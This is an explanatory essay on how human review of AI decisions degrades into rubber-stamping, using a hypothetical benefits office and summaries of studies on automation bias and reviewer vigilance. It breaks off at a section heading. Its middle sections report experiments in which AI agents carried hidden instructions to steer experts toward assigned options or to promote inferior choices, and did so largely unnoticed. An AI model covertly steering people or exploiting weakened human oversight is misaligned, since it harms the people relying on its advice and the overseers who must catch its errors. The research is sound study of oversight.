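# From AI assistance to rubber-stamping: how human oversight of AI judgments erodes

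## The three stages, and what a person needs in order to oversee

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors what an AI system produces and intervenes when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Hospitals, insurers, software companies, government offices and armed forces rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

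It is easy to assign a person to oversee an AI, but as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, this does not ensure that the person catches its mistakes. In many organisations the person's role also changes over time. At first the AI helps the person make judgments. Later the AI makes the judgments and the person checks them. Eventually the person approves them almost without reading them. This last stage is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without the examination that others assume took place.

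### Assistance, review and approval

The three stages differ in who produces the first full answer, what the person examines, and what happens to a case if the person does no work on it.

In the assistance stage, the person examines the case and forms the judgment, while the AI supplies information, advice or parts of the work. If she does nothing, there is no decision. In the review stage, the AI produces a judgment first, and the person examines it and can change it. A case she has not touched waits in a queue. In the approval stage, the person signs off on the AI's judgment with little or no examination, so when she does no real work on a case, the AI's judgment takes effect unchanged.

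A caseworker in a hypothetical benefits office works seven hours a day. Before the office uses any AI, she decides 10 claims a day, spending 42 minutes on each. The office then buys a system that collects an applicant's records, adds up the income and lists missing documents, which raises her total to 14 claims a day. A year later the managers, facing a backlog, switch on a function that drafts the whole decision. Two colleagues leave and the office does not replace them. The daily target gradually rises towards the number of claims the fastest caseworkers decide.

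| | Assistance | Review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the first full answer | Caseworker | AI | AI |
| What she examines | The file, with the AI's summary | The AI's draft, with the file behind it | A line on a screen |
| If she does no work on a case | No decision exists | The draft waits | The draft takes effect with the rest of the batch |
| Cases per day | 14 | 42 | 210 |
| Minutes per case | 30 | 10 | 2 |

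One claim comes from a cleaner whose employer paid her three months of arrears at once in March. The AI counts the March payslip as an ordinary month, which puts the cleaner's income over the limit. In the assistance stage, the caseworker works out the entitlement herself, and she will probably notice the word "arrears" when the March figure looks odd. In the review stage, she reads a draft refusal with a tidy reason, "income above threshold", and has to decide whether to open the payslip. If reading a full file takes eight minutes, she still has just enough time. In the approval stage, she has two minutes, so she can read the full file in only a few cases.

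Her job description is the same in all three stages: "decides claims and is responsible for each decision." An outsider could spot the move from assistance to review, because somebody had to switch on the drafting function. The move from review to approval is much harder to spot, because both stages end in the same click on the same screen and differ in what she did before clicking.

### What a person needs in order to oversee

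Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, meaning she can change what happens. She has epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk. She has self-control, which someone who is exhausted or drunk lacks (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). And she has fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

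These conditions are philosophers' categories, and an office manager would struggle to check them. Six more practical requirements cover most of the same ground.

A reviewer first needs an independent view, because without an answer of her own she can only judge whether the AI's answer looks plausible. According to Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke's *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a person who starts from the AI's recommendation reasons backwards from it, trying to make sense of an analysis she took no part in, and this can bias her. As a check, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that generative models build and test, proposes that reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's, and that the organisation count how many decisions have such a record.

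She also needs access to the evidence, which takes more than permission to open the file. Gaube and colleagues split monitoring into three preconditions: the relevant cue must be available, the person must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. The cleaner's payslip is available at every stage, but detection fails because the screen shows a total and the word "arrears" is two clicks away.

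Interpreting the cue takes skill. The caseworker must know how the rules treat arrears, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that a reviewer be able to do the task unaided. It suggests measuring this ability by the share of seeded errors (known errors placed among the real cases) that the reviewer catches. People keep a skill by practising it, and caseworkers lose that practice when they no longer work out entitlements themselves.

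The person must have more time than a competent reviewer needs. If that is impossible, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that the action does not belong in a queue for human sign-off. Most of the benefits office's claims fail this test, because the reviewer has two minutes for a claim that takes eight.

A person can have formal authority to refuse but find it hard to use in practice. Gaube and colleagues list permission as one of the things a person needs to be able to intervene, and treat the feasibility of intervening, given the effort and cost, as a separate question. If rejecting a draft means filling out a four-page form, a caseworker who has the authority to reject it will use that authority less.

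Last, she needs a reason to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding should not hurt anyone's career where the employer measures throughput. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Our caseworker has such a target, so spending a careful hour on six difficult files counts against her.

The table marks what each stage tends to weaken in an office like this one.

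| Requirement | Assistance | Review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent view | Weakened if the AI's advice comes first | Weakened: the draft always comes first | Absent |
| Access to the evidence | Intact | Intact, but she can skip it | Present and unused |
| Skill | Mostly intact | Weakened: she decides few cases from scratch | Badly weakened, and new staff may never acquire it |
| Time | Intact | Weakened | Absent for most cases |
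| Authority to refuse | Intact | Intact | Intact on paper |
| A reason to use it | Intact: she has to decide anyway | Weakened | Reversed where targets reward speed |

None of these entries is inevitable. A review screen that hid the draft until the caseworker had entered her own answer would preserve much of the independent view, but would lose most of the time saved. Of the six requirements, authority survives longest and is the easiest to document, so an organisation can truthfully tell an auditor that a human may overrule every decision even when the other five have gone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need.

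### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose an AI has drafted 200 decisions for a caseworker, and 20 of them are wrong. The caseworker overrides 12 drafts, correcting eight that were wrong and replacing four that were right with wrong decisions.

Her catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that she detects and stops, is 8 of 20, or 40%. Her approval rate, the share of all the AI's outputs that she accepts, is 188 of 200, or 94%. The 12 wrong drafts that passed her review and took effect are escaped errors. With her four mistaken overrides, the office sends out 16 wrong decisions, compared with the 20 that the AI alone would have sent out.

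Offices usually have the approval rate, because the software logs it automatically, but it is a poor guide to the catch rate. At the same 94% approval rate, she catches 60% of the errors if all 12 of her overrides fall on wrong drafts, and none if they all fall on correct ones. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which drafts were wrong.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on automated decision aids, defines two kinds of escaped error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Suppose seven of the caseworker's 12 escaped errors are omissions, in which the AI overlooked something such as a second job visible only in the bank statements. The other five are commissions, refusals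 like the cleaner's, where a document in the file contradicts the draft. Following a recommendation against the available evidence also characterizes automation bias.

In an experiment with 80 undergraduates, Skitka counted how often people missed events that an aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. The students kept a marker on a moving target in a simulated flight while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions, with only one student following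 none.

The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, even though the aid made people miss things they would otherwise have seen. Exaggerated faith in the aid doesn't explain why the students followed it, because they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. These were students with a joystick task that took up most of their attention, so the numbers should not be applied to professionals reviewing a file.

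### Where the scheme comes from

The idea that a person's role changes by degrees as a machine takes over is older than modern AI. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people operate underwater vehicles and robot arms from a distance, and how the operator's role depends on the degree of automation. Their work gave engineers a ten-step scale of levels of automation, which runs from the person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. Two neighbouring steps in the middle differ only in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a set time.

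A scale like this describes who does what, but not how the arrangement affects the person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, examines that effect. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

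Automation makes both duties harder. Skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process suffers too, since it develops only through use and feedback. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

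Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" for a logical reason. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well.

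Only some of this applies to the benefits office. Unlike a chemical process, a claim doesn't change while someone checks it, so given time the caseworker can in principle reread it and find the arrears. The points about skill and attention apply much better. Mitchell and colleagues extend them to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and keep asking the user for permission. Users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to summarize the long-run effect.

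*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the single scale by dividing a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The three stages fit this model fairly well. Assistance automates the gathering and some of the analysis, review also automates the choice, and approval leaves the person a nominal role in carrying out the decision. Holmberg and colleagues add that organisations often move from supporting a decision to automating it without meaning to, simply because the tool they bought delivers a recommendation.

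They also present their own levels as examples along a spectrum, and the three stages should be read the same way. The National Academies' *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems* objects to the whole idea of levels because it implies that more automation always means less human control. The objection is fair, since an AI that searched every file for contradictions and showed them to the caseworker would do more of the work and also give her more control over the decision.

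The stages describe a common pattern, but some organisations depart from it. An insurer whose new system drafts decisions from the first day has skipped assistance. An office that never switches on the drafting function has stopped at assistance. One caseworker can be in two stages on the same afternoon, reviewing the refusals carefully and approving the awards with little scrutiny. Some people also return to an earlier stage, and not always on their managers' orders. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

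## The first stage: how AI advice shapes a judgment the person still makes

In the assistance stage, nothing is decided until the person decides. This is probably the safest of the three stages in most respects. But the AI's advice often arrives before the person has formed a view, and seeing it first can change her judgment.

### How advice acts when it comes first

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has to decide whether two people who share a flat are a couple, because a couple receives less than two single flatmates. The rules leave room for judgment. The office hasn't switched on the drafting function yet, but the system's summary of the file opens with the suggestion "probably a couple: same address for two years, joint electricity bill".

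The suggestion gives her a starting point. She now asks whether the file holds enough to show that these two people are not a couple, instead of asking how they live. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who have seen an answer adjust away from it, but usually not far enough. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. Experience doesn't reliably protect against it. In an experiment described in an article in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed prices influenced their judgments as strongly as those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

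The suggestion also affects which evidence she looks at. She opens the electricity bill because the summary mentions it, and finds that it is in both names. She now has less reason to open the bank statements, which show two people who keep their money entirely separate. She has correctly read every document she opened, but she chose those documents because the suggestion pointed to them.

Finally, she has to write down a reason, and the summary already contains one. She puts "Same address for two years, joint electricity bill" into her note. A week later she may remember it as her own reasoning, which is partly true, since she checked it and agreed.

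The influence of advice is hard to measure in ordinary work. When the caseworker follows the advice, it may have swayed her, or she may have reached the same answer without it, and the file looks the same either way. Telling the two apart requires varying the advice while keeping the case the same.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a common assumption in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026): the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, to analyse a dataset with the coding agent Claude Code.

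The data came from an invented farming cooperative whose board had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. The analysts had to choose a definition and make three other choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed Chinese press account, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

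For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise the option when the analysis reached that choice and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was told not to lie, invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. A fifth flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts were not told about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

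| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels, with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms | The whole membership | 81% |

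The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined which option that was, they would have matched it about half the time even if the agent's preference had made no difference. A better measure of the agent's influence is how much more often the analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. That gap was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. Assuming that nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, and they matched the agent by chance half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

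Most of the agent's influence was on people who had not yet taken a position. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press report on the trial, on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had stated one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might prefer the other option, so these analysts usually heard an honest case for only one side.

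Stating a preference first did little to protect analysts from the agent's influence. In 38 cases, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent raised its own. The analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. After the agent built the model and argued for a different option on two points, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". Thirty-eight cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but they give some reason to doubt the popular remedy of having people form a view before they see the AI's.

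The agent had a weaker and less certain effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended extending it, against 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about seven times in a hundred, and researchers usually want fewer than five. The study also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. That effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain.

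This is not very reassuring. By the time the analysts came to the recommendation, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so there was little left to decide. The estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis that they had not registered, Herdagdelen and colleagues tried to predict the recommendation from the coin flips for those four choices alone. They correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with the 61% they would have got by always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore weigh the last question independently and still tend to reach the recommendation predicted by the first four coin flips.

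### Borrowed reasons

Afterwards the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over its alternative, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in the result as those who had departed from it at least once. The two groups averaged 71 and 73 on a scale where 100 meant staking their professional reputation on the result, as 新智元 reports.

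The same article goes too far in likening all this to planting ideas in a sleeping mind. The questionnaire recorded people's reasons but not where those reasons came from, and people persuaded by a good argument will naturally repeat it. Some of the analysts may also have thought of the argument themselves. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or merely went along.

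Even on the most charitable reading, the analysts' explanations are poor evidence that they judged independently. Had the coins landed the other way, many of the same people would have defended the opposite choices, apparently with about as much confidence. A manager reading one of these write-ups would see a competent reason under the analyst's name and no sign that an agent had supplied it. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

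Following the agent is mostly reasonable in a single analysis. Both options were defensible every time, so nobody made an error by following it, and an analyst who is new to farming might sensibly accept a well-argued suggestion, as she would from a colleague. It is harder to defend when many analyses rely on the same agent. When the researchers ran an agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. If ten teams use that agent and reach the same conclusion, a reader may count ten confirmations when the evidence is closer to one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, relays the researchers' warning about such false consensus.

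The 86% figure should not be generalized far beyond this trial. Registering an analysis plan stops a team from choosing its tests after seeing the results, but the researchers registered theirs only after 17 participants had started. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the agent was instructed to argue for a side, which an ordinary assistant is not. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A caseworker who has decided housing claims for ten years starts with more opinions than they did. However, IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

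### What the analysts gained

The analysts influenced by the agent also did better work than those without it. Eleven further analysts did the same task without the agent, and reviewers who did not know which analyses had been done with it checked all 61. They found serious flaws of method or coding in six of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) and three of the 50 done with it (6%). The analysts who used the agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

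These 11 people had chosen to work without the agent. Because of the coin flips, the 86% is strong evidence about what the agent's preference caused, but nobody was randomly assigned to work alone. People who decline an AI agent in 2026 may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or how seriously they take a paid study. The gap between 55% and 6% is too wide to attribute to chance, even with so few people, but some unknown part of it may reflect those differences. Still, the agent probably has some real benefit, and any organisation concerned about the loss of independence has to weigh that loss against the flaws the agent prevents.

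Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals who all used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, and they finished less of the test as a result. This seems at odds with the Anthropic trial, in which expertise made no reliable difference. The results probably differ because the hiring test had wrong answers, which an expert can recognise, while both options in the Anthropic trial were sound.

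Advice that changes someone's judgment isn't always harmful, either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and favoured considerations that supported what they already leaned towards. On average, its advice still moved participants away from their initial leanings, because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected the AI to harden people's views. A person who changes her mind on learning something relevant is judging well. In the Anthropic trial, however, the agent could argue persuasively for either option, so the direction in which the analysts moved depended more on the coin toss than on the merits of the options.

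### When the advice is wrong

When one option is better than the others, a person who follows bad advice ends up worse off and may not notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, before and after talking to an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisors raised the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option five- to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading advisor helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The participants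 were lay people and these advisors were built to mislead them, so the experiment provides little evidence about skilled people using honest tools, but it does show that people's ratings of helpfulness are a poor measure of whether the advice helped them.

People still often cite a 2023 mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues to show how AI advice affects professionals. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, with an AI's suggested grade on each one. The researchers had arranged for some of the suggestions to be wrong. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) reports that a wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists from around 80% to about 22%, and that of very experienced radiologists from nearly 80% to 45%.

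Experience helped. When the AI was wrong, the veterans were right about twice as often as the others, though still less than half the time. The study compared these results with scans on which the AI was correct, so we can't tell how any of these radiologists would have done unaided. And because the experimenters planted the errors, the numbers measure how radiologists in 2023 responded to wrong advice, not how often a present-day tool gives it.

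A study of knee scans from later that year did compare work with and without the AI. Spichak reports that 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments, and that their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI's help. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. In 1,000 readings, that would be 128 mistakes without the AI and 36 with it, of which perhaps 17 came from following the AI. So the AI introduced some errors but removed many more, which resembles what Skitka found with students using a flight simulator.

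An average like this can hide people who do worse with the advice. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but the result conflicts with the idea that the best people can safely be left to use advice as they see fit, and hospitals presumably rely on their best readers for the difficult cases.

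### What the person keeps

At this stage the person still has her skill, the file and the authority to refuse, and her knowledge helps. In a study of how people use Claude Code, economic researchers at Anthropic found that users who knew the subject of their work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, and that this knowledge mattered more than coding skill.

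The same researchers describe a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. People who hand over the earlier steps this way may have less control than they think, even if they keep the final decision. In the analysts' trial, the choices of measure, method, coverage and weighting were all decisions about how to do the analysis, and together they largely settled what the analyst recommended.

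The caseworker may already have stopped judging independently, and she has little chance of noticing. A caseworker who has forgotten how to work out an entitlement will find out the first time the system is down. But one whose view came from the first line of a summary feels as sure as before, remembers her decision correctly and can give a good reason for it. If asked whether she would have called the two people in the flat a couple without the suggestion, she would probably say yes. To test this, the office would have to give the same file, without the suggestion, to other caseworkers and see what they decide.

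## The second stage: why reviewing an AI's judgments misses errors

Once the benefits office switches on the drafting function, the caseworker no longer works out each decision herself before checking it. She only checks the AI's draft. But much of what made her checks effective came from having worked out the answer first.

### Checking an answer someone else produced

Suppose the cleaner with the arrears normally earns 1,200 euros a month, the limit is 1,500, and her March payslip shows 1,950. A caseworker deciding the claim from scratch goes through the payslips in order and writes down 1,200 each for January and February. She expects another 1,200 for March, so the 1,950 surprises her. She looks for a reason and finds the word "arrears".

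A reviewer starts from a draft refusal that gives the March income as 1,950 and the limit as 1,500. She checks the March total against the file and looks up the limit. Every figure in the draft is correct, but the refusal is still wrong because March was not an ordinary month. She never went through January and February, so the March figure didn't surprise her.

This reviewer was fairly conscientious. Her check could have caught a mistyped number or a figure from someone else's payslip, because those would not have matched the file. It was much less likely to catch an omission.

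An experiment on emissions data found a similar difference between kinds of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The researchers had set the values by hand, so they controlled where the errors were. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

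The workers caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. Lack of knowledge probably explains some of this gap. The workers had read only three screens of instructions, and they might have got the same tables wrong on their own. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so they can't separate the difficulty of the rules from the effect of seeing an answer first.

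The workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 on tables with a correct one, so a manager who checked the time logs for careless reviews would have found nothing unusual.

### Ability to tell and willingness to object

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. The workers who had to type flagged fewer values. They let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was similar, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

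Psychologists who study detection distinguish between how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence she needs before she objects. The typing requirement seems to have mainly changed the workers' willingness to object. That can still do harm when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Querying a correct refusal takes the caseworker a few minutes, but letting a wrong one through may leave the cleaner unable to pay her rent. A form that discourages correct and mistaken objections equally would leave the caseworker's accuracy about the same and the claimants worse off.

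The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than their age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics rejected more correct values, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar result from experiments on logic puzzles, in which people with more trust in AI accepted more of a chatbot's wrong answers.

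This doesn't mean that an office should hire only sceptics. Nobody assigned the workers their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Suspicion also helped because more than half of the scored values were wrong. If only one draft in fifty were wrong, the same readiness to object would produce many more mistaken overrides for each error caught.

Two other variations made no meaningful difference. One was a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of the workers, which may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The other was whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong. Three tables may be too few to create a lasting impression. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains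 that the researchers included these ten to establish the system's credibility. But the experiment had no group that started without them, so it can't show how much difference they made.

### Why reviewers look less closely

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" on the AI, the term often used when a reviewer misses such errors, covers several mechanisms with different causes. They argue that the usual responses, training or a new procedure, will not address all of them. Four mechanisms matter most for someone reviewing an AI's work, and each has been studied in a separate line of experiments.

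The best known is automation bias, in which people follow a recommendation against the available evidence. In the flight simulator, students with an aid missed many of the events it failed to announce, while students without one caught nearly all of the same events. Skitka argued that general carelessness could not explain this difference. Having the aid changed how people monitored the gauges. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that unaided participants outperformed those with a highly reliable aid, but this result applies only to the events on which the aid failed. The aid helped modestly on the rest, though people still cite the result to argue that automation makes people worse.

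A reviewer can follow a wrong recommendation for several reasons. The caseworker may never open the cleaner's payslip. She may open it, see the word "arrears", and assume that the system has already allowed for it. Or she may look at the word without taking it in, because she is looking for the figure 1,950 and has found it. Requiring her to open every document would help only in the first case.

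Complacency means checking too little because the system usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the system's failures.

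Some people in the constant-reliability group had a system that was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability itself contributes to complacency. The effect also depended on having other tasks. When people only had to watch the system, they detected its failures very well. Complacency therefore seems more like a way of dividing limited attention than like laziness, and a caseworker who also has to answer calls and emails must divide her attention too.

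Attention also fades with time on a task. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after the British air force found that radar operators were missing submarines late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. File review is only loosely comparable, because each double step was over in an instant, whereas a draft stays on the screen and the caseworker has to respond to every draft. She can reread a paragraph if she notices that her mind has wandered, although people often don't notice.

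The last mechanism is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

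Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Fewer errors may escape in total, but mainly because the AI makes fewer of them. Complacency adds to the problem, since a consistently good AI gives the reviewer little reason to look for errors. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the rule errors even though wrong values were common, so the same people may well catch a smaller share in a real job. A later section covers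 how reviewers change over months of mostly correct drafts.

### Physicians and a failing AI

A reliable system can also get worse without warning. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation, in which nothing on the screen indicates that the system has changed and the person has to infer it from scattered errors while working.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues' *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether physicians notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers in advance. It was right on nine of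 the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors and missed 42%. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught about half.

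Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half judged each recording alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Schlicker and colleagues expected the people who judged first to be better at resisting the AI's wrong answers, but in the last block they were less accurate, at 52% compared with 65% for the other group. With only 24 people in each group, the difference is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm, but there was no evidence that it helped.

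Participants' first answers, recorded before they saw the AI's, did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. From the second block on, these first answers were more accurate than the ones participants gave with the AI. In the last block, this could happen because the AI was always wrong. It disagreed with participants when they had judged a recording correctly and agreed when they had not, so its answers could only draw them away from correct judgments or confirm their mistakes.

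Most participants did not notice that the AI was failing. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Participants lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Those who judged first even lost confidence in their unaided answers, which were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

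The 58% is not a reliable estimate of what a hospital's own doctors would do. A complete failure within 40 recordings is an extreme case, and the last block combined it with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell which caused the final drop. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. A doctor in a clinic has more evidence that could expose a wrong answer, but also less time and more distractions. The doctors' experience made no difference to the results, but a trial with only 11 experienced doctors would probably detect only a large effect.

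### What explanations add

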